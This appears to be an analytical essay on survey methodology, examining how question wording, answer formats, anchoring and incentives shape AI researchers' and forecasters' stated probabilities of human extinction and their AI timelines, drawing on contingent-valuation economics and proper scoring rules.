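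(0.9 × 9%) + (0.1 × 81%) = 16.2%

Hardly anyone can believe that weaker AI is nine times as dangerous.

Disempowerment is a better explanation for the discrepancy. Some researchers may picture a future in which machines make all the decisions and people live comfortably, and may call it "on balance bad" or even good. The direct question specifies disempowerment as severe as extinction, but respondents who read it quickly could miss this. For this to explain the whole discrepancy, disempowerment that respondents don't consider extremely bad would have to account for at least 7 of the 16 percentage points. Asking the direct question about extinction alone would show whether that is plausible.

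Support theory can explain the gap even if no respondent misread a question. The direct question treats the alternative to catastrophe as one vague possibility, while the five-outcome question splits it into four. Suppose extinction has a support of 1 and "no extinction" has a support of 5. The judged probability of extinction is then 1/6, or about 17%. If listing four better outcomes doubles the support for the alternative, the probability falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

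Partition dependence also predicts a higher answer to the direct question, because an equal share is 50% there and only 20% in the five-outcome question. If people gave equal shares a weight of 24%, and gave the other 76% to a real belief of 5.5%, their answers would match both means:

(0.24 × 50%) + (0.76 × 5.5%) ≈ 16.2%

(0.24 × 20%) + (0.76 × 5.5%) ≈ 9%

On this account, both questions exaggerate how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. But the bias can't be equally strong in everyone. If it were, nobody could give "extremely bad" less than 4.8%, but about 42% of respondents gave it less than 5%. A strong effect on a minority would fit the data better. For instance, some people write 50% when they have no idea. If one respondent in six did this on the direct question and would otherwise have answered 5%, the mean would rise by about 7 points, enough to explain the entire gap, and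 the median might not move.

AI Impacts has published anonymised answers, which could be used to count how many people wrote 50% and check what probability they gave to "extremely bad". A new experiment could offer some respondents only three outcomes: extremely good, extremely bad and anything in between. With the weights above, the mean for "extremely bad" should rise from 9% to about 12%. If it stayed at 9%, partition dependence would be a poor explanation.

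### Extinction cause by cause

XPT's forecasters gave probabilities of human extinction by 2100 from particular causes and from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median total as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. A reader's comment below the announcement lists the superforecasters' medians for separate causes as 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. These add up to 0.46%, less than half of their total. The experts' medians were 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war, which add up to 3.55% before including pathogens and natural causes.

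Support theory predicts the opposite, that the parts will add up to more than the whole. Some of the shortfall comes from causes missing from these sums, such as asteroids, natural pandemics and dangers nobody has thought of. Much of the rest could come from adding medians. Suppose three forecasters each give a different cause 3% and the other two causes 0.1% each. Each forecaster is consistent, with a total of 3.2%, but the median for each cause is 0.1%, so the three medians add up to only 0.3%.

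The same thing happened in a 2019 survey of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues cite. The median probabilities for the five outcomes of HLMI, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. They total 75%, although the five outcomes cover every possibility.

Medians always add up if forecasters rank in the same order on every cause, so that whoever gives the highest number for AI also gives the highest for nuclear war, and so on. Forecasters in XPT came closer to this than the three imaginary forecasters do, because those who gave high numbers for AI tended to give high numbers for nuclear war and pathogens too. Another problem with the experts' figures is that the 3% comes from AI experts alone, while the 6% comes from specialists in several fields. Experts on nuclear and biological risks put extinction by AI at 2%, and experts on existential risk in general put it at 4.75%.

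If each person's answers add up, the means will too, but a few very high answers can dominate a mean. It would be better to subtract each forecaster's parts from their total and report the median difference, much as LEAP's analysts calculated AI's share of the risk for each person. Researchers have collected such breakdowns since at least 2008, when participants in an informal survey at an Oxford conference gave medians of 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 and 19% for extinction from any cause.

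The adding-up test carries over to AI surveys in a stricter form. If someone's probabilities for separate causes add up to more than her total, a limited income can't explain the excess, and clear definitions can rule out overlap between the causes. But the test works only if respondents can give answers that don't add up. A survey that requires answers to total 100% constrains them much as a limited income would. A researcher whose first thoughts about the five outcomes of HLMI total 130% has to cut 30 points somewhere, and readers never learn that she did or which outcome she cut.

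## How much do the wording and the answer format move the numbers?

AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a lower probability when they divided 100% among five possibilities than when they wrote one number for extinction. Economists have long known that question format also affects willingness to pay. People usually seem to value a good more when they vote on a stated price than when they are asked how much they would pay. Thomas Brown and colleagues compared the two formats in 1996 by asking for real and hypothetical donations to remove roads near the rim of the Grand Canyon. The format mattered far more for the hypothetical donations.

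### The first price mentioned

In 1998 Donald Green, Karen Jacowitz, Daniel Kahneman and Daniel McFadden published an experiment on anchoring. They asked visitors to a San Francisco science museum how much they would pay each year to save 50,000 seabirds from small oil spills. They first asked some of the visitors whether they would pay a particular amount.

| Question before the open one | Mean amount people then offered |
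|---|---|
| None | $64 |
| Would you pay $5? | $20 |
| Would you pay $400? | $143 |

The two prices differed by $395 and the average offers by $123, so each extra dollar in the first question raised the average offer by about 31 cents. The team found similar patterns when people estimated physical quantities, which do have a correct answer.

A pull of this kind may not change a household's first vote, but it can change the answer to a second question, which many surveys add to learn more from each person. Suppose a plan is worth $100 to a household and the interviewer first asks about a price of $150. If that price pulls the household's valuation a third of the way toward it, to about $117, the household still votes no. Asked next about $110, the household votes yes, although it would have voted no if the interviewer had started at $110.

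But Green and colleagues also estimated a higher average from votes than from open answers, so a stated price must do more than move people's valuations partway toward it. Some people may take $150 as a hint about what a reasonable person would pay, and others may say yes to be agreeable.

### Paying, accepting and surviving

Hausman criticized the surveys because people demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies of this gap in 2002 and found that people demanded, on average, about seven times as much as they would pay. In 2014, Tuba Tuncel and James Hammitt put the ratio at about 3.3, using 76 studies and a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extreme ratios.

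Carson stressed the lack of close substitutes. Income also plays a part, because it limits what a household can pay but not what it can demand. Psychologists add loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In well-known experiments, students who had just received a coffee mug asked about twice as much to sell it as other students would pay for one, although mugs are cheap and easy to replace. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that such gaps arise because people misunderstand the procedure, citing their finding that the gap for mugs disappeared after careful training. But in 2011 Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden reported that the same training did not remove the gap for lotteries.

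Paying to protect a coast and accepting money for damage to it are different trades, so a household can reasonably name different amounts. Economists' choice between the two questions should depend partly on whether the public already has a right to the clean coast. The NOAA panel recommended asking what people would pay because that is the cautious choice.

For forecasts, the nearest equivalent is to ask some people for the chance that humanity goes extinct and others for the chance that it survives. The two answers should total 100%, and neither income nor ownership can explain a gap. In 2013, John Payne and colleagues asked some people for the chance that they would live to a certain age, and others for the chance that they would die by that age. The first group's answers implied lives seven to nine years longer than the second group's.

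None of ESPAI's three extinction questions asks about survival. A researcher who thinks humanity will almost certainly survive might answer 5% when asked about extinction, because 5% looks like a small number, but 99% when asked about survival, which implies an extinction risk of only 1%.

Research on weather forecasts is more reassuring. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments by Susan Joslyn and colleagues in which positive or negative wording had only a small effect, and it mattered much more whether the forecast suited the decision people had to make. But participants were given a probability to use, which is easier than producing one.

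### Seventeen years or thirty-four

AI Impacts asks for timelines in two formats and assigns each respondent to one of them for the whole survey. Half the respondents name the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half give the probability that it will happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines answers from both formats.

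One group therefore thought that HLMI would more likely than not arrive within 20 years, while the other gave it less than an even chance of arriving within 30. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random and the groups were large, so a real difference of opinion between them is very unlikely to explain the gap. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The gap between formats is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it doesn't explain that shift, because AI Impacts used both formats each time. The shift was also statistically significant among people who saw fixed probabilities, and even the later of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was earlier than the 2022 combined estimate of 37 years. The surveys are therefore weaker evidence of when researchers expect HLMI than of the shift toward earlier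 dates.

The fixed years may work as anchors. A respondent with only a vague opinion might write a low number for the first period, a middling one for the second and a higher one for the third, say 10%, 30% and 60%. With periods of 10, 20 and 50 years, a straight line between the last two answers reaches 50% after 40 years. With periods of 5, 10 and 25 years and the same answers, the line would reach 50% after 20 years. AI Impacts could test this by varying the periods.

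Fixed probabilities can distort answers in the other direction, because they may lead people to assume that the event will happen. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never match humans at everything can't honestly name a year by which the chance is 90%.

Another survey of AI researchers used the same two formats. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first be able to feel and perceive the world from a point of view of its own. The survey ran in May 2024 and produced these medians:

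| Format | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 | 5% in 2024, 30% by 2034, 60% by 2100 |
| Fixed probabilities | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100 | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2075 |

The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the dates for a 50% chance. Changing the format therefore does not always produce the doubling seen in ESPAI, which may depend on the subject or on which years respondents see.

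For 2100, though, the two formats give different results. Researchers put the chance of AI having subjective experience by then at 70% in one format and 90% in the other. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people who saw fixed probabilities couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. In a separate question, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Combined with a 90% chance by 2100, that leaves no chance of it first happening after 2100.

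Researchers and the public also gave the same median years, 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. They may share a view of the subject or just prefer round years.

### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI's two questions about full automation produced an even larger gap. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the dates for HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation) should be close, but the combined forecasts reach 50% in 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

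Reluctance to employ machines shouldn't explain this, because both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. Both also told them to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. But Grace and colleagues list other differences between the two sets of questions:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption.
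- People who received the FAOL question first had to say when four occupations could be automated: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher.
- They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and date that too.

The missing assumption probably explains only a little. A world war could delay automation by decades, but researchers would have to think such a disaster very likely for it to move the 50% date by almost seventy years.

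Thinking of the last occupation may matter more. Full automation can't come before machines can do the hardest job, so a respondent who has just put that job in 2100 can't reasonably put FAOL in 2050. The same person, asked about "every task", might picture the tasks of an ordinary working day and forget the hardest ones, which would make 2047 too early. But the job that came to mind might also have been unusually hard to automate, and anchoring on its date might have made 2116 too late.

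The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL reach a 10% chance only ten years apart, in 2027 and 2037, but they reach a 50% chance sixty-nine years apart. Many of those who answered about occupations apparently expected some kinds of work to remain unautomated for a very long time.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. A new survey could ask some people about HLMI only after they had named the hardest task they could think of and estimated when AI would be able to do it. If their HLMI dates moved towards 2116, this extra step would explain the gap, rather than the word "occupation". Adamczewski combines the answers to the two questions into a single forecast, but this doesn't explain why they differ.

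### From 5% to one in fifteen million

The largest known effect of this kind was found among members of the public. Alongside XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about the same risks. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. Both medians were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

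The institute then asked the same people again and gave them ten examples of known probabilities. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. This time, people filled in the X in "1 in X". The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

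The first number had fallen by a factor of 750,000, and the second by a factor of 600,000. Taken literally, the typical graduate now thought human extinction this century was less likely than a given baby becoming president.

The examples and the answer format had changed at the same time. People were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new request as a hint that their first answers were too high.

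In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. Karger didn't know whether they had misjudged the probability or only meant that the risk was very low. If they only meant that it was very low, neither 5% nor one in fifteen million was their actual estimate.

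The "1 in X" format can also confuse people, because a larger X means a smaller risk. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers may wrongly take a 1 in 700 chance to be greater than 1 in 500. But the same paper notes that percentages below 1% are awkward because they need decimals.

A better experiment would assign people at random to four groups. Two groups would give percentages and two would fill in X, and one group of each pair would see the list of examples. This would separate the effect of the list from the effect of the format. A fifth group could see only common events, such as a die landing on five, to test whether a list of more likely events raises the answers.

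### Could researchers' answers fall as far?

At the time of Karger's interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the method on experts or superforecasters. Katja Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025 that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. She gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI's 5% means a tiny probability.

She argues that a respondent who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to write a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they too were trying to express tiny numbers. People who think more about the subject should come across other rare events and lower their estimates, but the ESPAI respondents who had thought about it most did not give lower probabilities than the rest. Even if the effect proved common, no one would yet know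 which method gives better answers.

The last point is the strongest. The first shows that rounding alone can't turn a tiny number into 5%, but the graduates' median was also 5% before it collapsed. The people who had thought more may have read many arguments about AI without ever comparing its dangers with those of lightning.

Her point about the 10% and 50% answers is good, but it is a better defense of the mean than of the median. At least half of the graduates must have answered 5% or less at first. The median would have fallen just as far if those graduates had switched to tiny fractions and everyone else had kept the same answer.

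The same could happen in ESPAI, where 53% of those who answered the basic extinction question gave less than 10%. If all of them really meant zero, the median would drop from 5% to zero, but the mean would fall by at most 5.3 percentage points (53% of 10%), from 16.2% to about 11%. An argument for caution based on the mean would still hold, but a headline about the typical researcher would not.

The XPT experts' answers might move less than the graduates' did, because many of the experts had studied these risks for years. ESPAI's respondents know a great deal about AI, but few had taken a particular interest in its social impact, so their answers may move more like the graduates'. AI Impacts could test this by giving the "1 in X" question to a few hundred respondents chosen at random.

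### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

The mean has a different weakness, since a few answers of 50% can raise it a lot. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people who write 50% often mean "fifty-fifty" as a way of saying they have no idea. Teenagers in a large American survey put their chance of dying within a year far above the true rate of less than one in a thousand, partly because many wrote 50%.

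Smaller numbers can be vague too. If a researcher rounds to the nearest five percentage points, an answer of 5% could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. Grace wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers in ESPAI stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean. For example, if a fifth of respondents wrote 1% and meant zero, the mean would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

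Describing a risk in words instead of numbers can also mislead. Karger recalls that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about extinction by AI, she described herself as an optimist and put the chance at about 15%. Someone who heard only the word "optimist" would have guessed a much lower number.

### Choosing from a list

Survey designers can avoid some of this vagueness by offering a list of answers, but respondents then take hints from the list. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When "more than two and a half hours" was the highest option, 16% chose it. When "up to two and a half hours" was the lowest option, 38% reported watching more than that. People seem to assume that the middle of a list describes the average person. Economists face the same risk when they show households a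 card listing possible payments.

For probabilities, the spacing of the options also matters. ESPAI asked whether AI that does nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was an "even chance", which the survey defined as 41–60%. Bands that wide suit a question on which opinion is divided. In a question about extinction, 0.1% and 15% would fall in the same bottom band. A list that ran 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on would separate them, but it would also make tiny answers seem normal. A respondent who chose the middle option without much thought would report a risk of one in a thousand.

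A plain line from 0 to 1 avoids such hints but gives people little help. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which experts on cancer of the oesophagus marked probabilities on a line labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1, and felt uncomfortable with so little guidance. When they had to mark several probabilities on one line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. The researchers also tried asking how many of a hundred imagined patients would show a symptom, and asking the experts to choose between lotteries. The experts found many of the lotteries hard to imagine because the situations were so rare or unethical, and lotteries about human extinction would presumably be even harder to imagine.

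### Three scenarios for 2030

A public argument began in November 2025 over the LEAP question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own verdict in 2030. The question offered three scenarios: slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected first to the scenarios.

In the slow-progress scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario described less progress, and the critic thought this would push people towards expecting more from AI.

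One of the LEAP report's authors replied in the comments that respondents only had to pick the closest scenario, so anyone who expected less could still choose "slow". Some panellists had even thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. These are fair answers to the charge that the options were unreasonable. But the television question shows that even reasonable options can influence people's answers, and only a comparison with a different set of scenarios could show whether that happened here. The author said that LEAP includes tests of this kind and that the institute would publish more about them.

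The gap between HLMI and FAOL is weaker evidence for the effect of wording than the critic suggested. The critic attributed it to changing essentially one word, but the FAOL question also came after several others and lacked the assumption about science.

The critic's other complaint was that the institute had reported the predicted shares as probabilities. Suppose that a panellist sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is then

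(0.1 × 70%) + (0.9 × 20%) = 25%

Another panellist, who trusts the panel to be unanimous and correct, would give the same 25% only if he thought rapid progress had a 25% chance. Readers can't distinguish these two people by their survey answers.

The report's author defended the question because it can be scored. In 2030, people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can reward accurate predictions. That is a good reason to ask about shares, but not to report them as probabilities. The institute could have kept the question and also asked panellists for their own probability of each scenario.

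### Which format is right?

AI Impacts already uses split-sample tests to detect these effects, as economists do. But economists have also been able to choose a format. They favour votes on a stated price largely because, under certain conditions, a person's best strategy in such a vote is to answer truthfully, which gives economists a reason to trust the votes when votes and open questions disagree. They can also compare each format with real payments, as Brown and colleagues did.

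Nobody has a similar argument for preferring fixed years to fixed probabilities, or percentages to "1 in X". Paying people for accurate forecasts wouldn't show which format is better, because 5% and 1 in 20 would earn the same payment. If AI Impacts dropped one of its two timeline formats, its results would look more precise only because readers could no longer see the 17-year gap between the two formats.

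Experiments may eventually show which ways of asking about unlikely events produce the most accurate answers, which theory can't do. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods for forecasting such events among the Forecasting Research Institute's next research topics. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov that compares ways of asking about unlikely events, such as deaths from bee stings or lightning, where researchers can check answers against official records. After a few hundred participants, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not last. A method that works for bee stings may also fail for extinction, for which there are no records to learn from.

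Timelines allow a closer test, because ESPAI respondents used both formats to predict 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. They expected many of these within a few years. As machines reach the milestones, AI Impacts can compare each format's dates with the actual ones. If one format proves consistently more accurate, that would be the first good reason to prefer its date for HLMI.

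## Do respondents have a reason to answer carefully and truthfully?

A household that overstates in a survey what it would pay for escort ships loses nothing, because it won't be billed. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found 59 studies that reported both what people said they would pay and what they paid, and kept 28. They dropped comparisons in which the question format also differed between the hypothetical and real payments, since these mix two effects. In the median comparison, people stated 1.35 times what they paid. The mean ratio was 2.60 because a few ratios were very large, including one of 25 to 1. The ratio also tended to rise with the amount stated. They estimate that people who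 say $10 will pay about $10, while people who say $32.50 will pay about half of what they say. But these estimates depend on the statistical model, and their simplest model predicts that people who say $7.18 will pay $3.89.

Later reviews put the average ratio of hypothetical to real spending near two. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reached that figure from 87 studies, and *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reached it from 131. Wuyang Hu thinks even this may be too low, because the "real" spending happens in experiments, where people may know somebody is watching.

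Researchers have tried several remedies. Crane (2018), in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, reports how much each reduced the gap in the studies that Penn and Hu reviewed:

| Remedy | What researchers do | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell people that respondents often overstate what they would pay, and ask them not to | 41% |
| Certainty question | Ask people how sure they are of their answer, and adjust for doubt | 99% |
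| Stressing consequences | Tell people that their honest answers matter | 95% |

If people say they would pay $20 for something but would really pay only $10, a warning would lower their answer to about $16, and either of the other remedies would lower it to close to $10.

The 99% figure needs some caution. In 1997, Patricia Champ and colleagues used respondents' certainty to correct stated donations. A common version of the method counts an unsure yes as a no, which can only lower the total. Researchers who know what people paid can also look for the level of certainty that makes the survey match those payments, but an agency that has only the survey can't.

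The best-known warning, introduced by Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor in 1999, told respondents that more people say yes in surveys than vote yes when the money is real. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, call its effects erratic and object that researchers tend to count anything that lowers the numbers as a success. A respondent might take the warning as a hint that the plan is worse than it sounds, or that other people will avoid the tax. Carson and Groves prefer a milder version that only asks people to check that they could afford to pay. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, offer an explanation for the mixed results that is more favorable to warnings. Warnings work better where the bias is larger, so some failures may come from studies with little bias to remove.

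### Why a single vote invites the truth

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves regard hypothetical bias as ill-defined. In a 2007 analysis, they asked instead whether a survey is consequential, meaning that a respondent's answer might affect a decision the respondent cares about. An early version, written with Mark Machina, appears in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000).

If a survey can't affect anything a person cares about, that person is equally well off whatever they answer. People may still tell the truth out of habit or courtesy, but economic theory doesn't predict whether they will tell the truth, exaggerate or do something else. Carson and Groves therefore think experiments with such questions reveal nothing about surveys that can influence policy.

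A consequential survey gives people a reason to choose their answers, though not always the true ones. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, set out four conditions that together make the truth a person's best answer:

- The person cares about the outcome.
- The authority can make people pay.
- The question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project.
- More yes votes make the project more likely, at least some of the time, and never less likely.

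The proof is short. Suppose that the escort ships would cost a household $60 in tax and are worth $100 to it, and that its yes vote raises the chance of the plan passing by some small amount r. Voting yes instead of no is then worth

r × ($100 − $60) = r × $40

which is positive however small r is. If the ships are worth only $30 to the household, a yes vote is worth r × (−$30), and the household should vote no. Its guesses about how other people will vote may change r but can't change the sign. A survey of a random sample, which the government may or may not follow, therefore gives the same reason for honesty as a binding referendum. It gives less reason for care, since few people will study maps of Alaska for a one-in-a-million chance of gaining $40.

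The argument fails when payment is voluntary. A household that wants escort ships should say it would donate $60 to a fund for them, because enough promises may persuade a charity to start the fund. Once the fund exists, the household can give nothing and hope that others will pay. Promises therefore overstate what the ships are worth to people and donations understate it, so the gap between the two exaggerates the survey's error. Respondents have a similar reason to say they would buy a new product, because a yes encourages a company to make it and they can decide later whether to buy it.

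An open-ended question also gives people a reason to misstate how much they value the ships. If the tax will be $60 whatever people write, and the government adds up their answers, a household that values the ships at $100 should write an enormous figure, and one that values them at $30 should write zero. But people who suspect that the government will charge more to those who offer more have a reason to write a lower figure. If they think it will only count how many households would pay at least the cost, the household that values the ships at $100 should write its best guess at the cost.

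In practice, open questions have produced many zeros and lower averages than votes have, so respondents do not usually exaggerate wildly. But each respondent may have a different idea of how the government will use the answers, and analysts cannot correct the total without knowing those ideas.

### Ticket stubs and trees

Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, tested the theory at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. Groups of visitors voted on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the night Cal Ripken Jr. set a new baseball record for consecutive games played. If a majority voted yes, a die roll decided whether the vote would count. In two versions of the experiment, people would get the stub free if the roll meant the vote didn't count.

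| Chance that a winning vote makes everyone pay | Otherwise | Voted yes | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 45.8% | 96 |
| 80% | no stub | 41.3% | 46 |
| 50% | no stub | 48.1% | 52 |
| 20% | no stub | 44.0% | 50 |
| 0% | no stub | 60.3% | 58 |
| 80% | free stub | 58.2% | 55 |
| 20% | free stub | 71.4% | 49 |

The share of yes votes stayed between 41% and 48%, with no trend, as long as the vote could count and nobody could get a free stub. A 20% chance of having to pay had about the same effect as certainty. More people said yes when the vote couldn't count, but that result rests on only 58 voters, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 27. The possibility of a free stub also raised the yes vote, which suggests that people will misreport what a thing is worth to them when they benefit from doing so. Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, conclude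 from a field experiment of this kind that a large literature based on inconsequential questions may not be relevant to contingent valuation.

Vossler and his co-authors had 220 people in Quebec each vote on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, at prices from C$10 to C$75. In three groups, a vote could lead to real payments and planting, and three of the projects went ahead. The fourth group was told only that a government agency would receive the results. For a medium-sized project, the fourth group's votes implied an average value of C$59.63, compared with C$45.05 in the group with the clearest rules for real payment.

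The participants also said how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. When Vossler and colleagues left out the 25 people in the fourth group who expected weak influence at most, they found no significant difference between the remaining 30 and the people who might actually have to pay. Thirty people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and people who expect the authorities to listen may differ from the rest in other ways.

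The result also fits the theory less well than it seems to. Only one of the 25 had answered "not at all". The others expected a weak or very weak influence, which should have been enough to make them vote truthfully, since a 20% chance was enough in Tucson. Perhaps "very weakly" is a polite way to say "not at all". But if nearly half the people in a survey meant for a government agency doubt that it will matter much, experiments with inconsequential questions may be more relevant than Carson and Groves allow.

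### What could an AI researcher gain by shading a number?

Carson and Groves's analysis of motives applies directly to surveys of AI researchers, but their solution doesn't. ESPAI respondents presumably care whether humanity survives and what governments do about AI, but they can give any number without penalty. A researcher who wants strict regulation has a reason to overstate the danger, and one who fears regulation has a reason to understate it.

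A single respondent has little influence on the result of either kind of survey. In the 2023 ESPAI, one respondent changing an answer from 5% to 100% would have raised the mean by 0.07 percentage points and hardly affected the median. But respondents also face no penalty for misreporting, and a person may do it to make a point without calculating its effect.

The choice between mean and median matters more to someone who only wants the published figure to be right. Suppose she believes the risk is 10% and expects eight other respondents to average 5%. She would have to write 50% to bring the mean of all nine answers to 10%. If the organisers publish the median and most of the others are below 10%, writing 50% has the same effect as writing 10%, so she may as well be honest. The median does not protect in this way against someone who wants the highest possible figure regardless of her beliefs.

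The remedies for hypothetical bias carry over poorly to surveys of AI researchers. Economists can warn people against overstating what they would pay because they know which way the error usually runs. Nobody knows whether AI researchers overstate or understate the risk of extinction, and a warning in either direction would mostly produce the number that whoever wrote the warning expected. Certainty questions work by counting a yes vote as a no when the respondent is unsure of it, but there is no similar default for a researcher who is unsure of a 5% estimate.

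Stressing the survey's influence could even make AI researchers' answers less honest. It gives a household facing a compulsory tax a reason to answer carefully and honestly, but it would give an AI researcher a stronger motive to distort the answer as well as a reason to think harder. Vossler and colleagues, whose respondents seemed to vote honestly, warn that people might vote less honestly on a hotly debated topic, where they have entrenched views or distrust the policymakers' aims.

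Researchers could vote on a policy instead, such as a costly delay to frontier AI, but the votes wouldn't reveal their probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and gives great weight to future generations might vote the same way as someone who puts it at 20% and worries more about the cost.

These judgements can attract a lot of attention. On 8 September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) said that they "shook the world" by acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of this. Taken literally, "non-zero" covers one in a billion as well as one in two, so the statement was presumably news because of who made it. Two days later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and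 others had backed the warning.

Scribner also collected estimates from well-known people, who don't all mean the same thing by "doom". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between 10% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, recently said 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

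People who publish a number under their own names have reputations to protect and causes to advance, so they have more reason than an anonymous ESPAI respondent to give a number that differs from what they believe. Their numbers may still influence the survey. A researcher with no firm view could repeat Hinton's 10%, or avoid it so as not to seem alarmist.

AI Impacts could test directly whether researchers shade their answers to influence policy. It could first ask them whether they favour more regulation of AI, then tell a random half that lawmakers will receive a summary of that half's answers. If supporters of regulation gave higher probabilities in that half than in the other half, and opponents gave lower ones, that would be evidence of shading. If the researchers who were told about the lawmakers only took longer to answer, the message would have encouraged care without much shading.

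### A payment that only survivors can collect

Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to be honest by paying them with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting the probability they believe. A common version is quadratic. A forecaster who reports the probability p receives 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't. If she really believes that the probability is q, she expects to earn

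q × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q) × (1 − p²) = 1 − q + q² − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it costs her nothing when p equals q. Honesty therefore pays best.

If the event is human extinction, nobody can collect the first payment. The forecaster's expected earnings shrink to

(1 − q) × (1 − p²)

which is highest at p = 0, whatever she believes. Suppose that the top payment is $100 and she thinks the risk is 10%:

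| Probability she reports | Expected pay for an ordinary event | Expected pay for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $90.00 | $90.00 |
| 10% | $91.00 | $89.10 |
| 20% | $90.00 | $86.40 |

For an ordinary event, she does best by reporting the 10% she believes. For extinction, every step above zero costs her money.

Paying in advance seems to solve the problem. The organisers could pay her 2p − p² now, the amount the quadratic rule would pay after extinction, and settle the difference of 1 − 2p if humanity survives. With a top payment of $100, a forecaster who reports 5% gets $9.75 now and another $90 if humanity survives. Her expected total is the same as under the ordinary rule, so she again does best by reporting honestly.

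But if the question is about extinction by 2100, the second payment comes more than seventy years later. A forecaster who expects to be dead by then may care only about the first payment, which is largest at p = 100%. She would collect $100 today and owe $100 in 2100. The repaired rule may therefore reward people for reporting that extinction is certain, whereas the usual rule rewards them for denying the risk.

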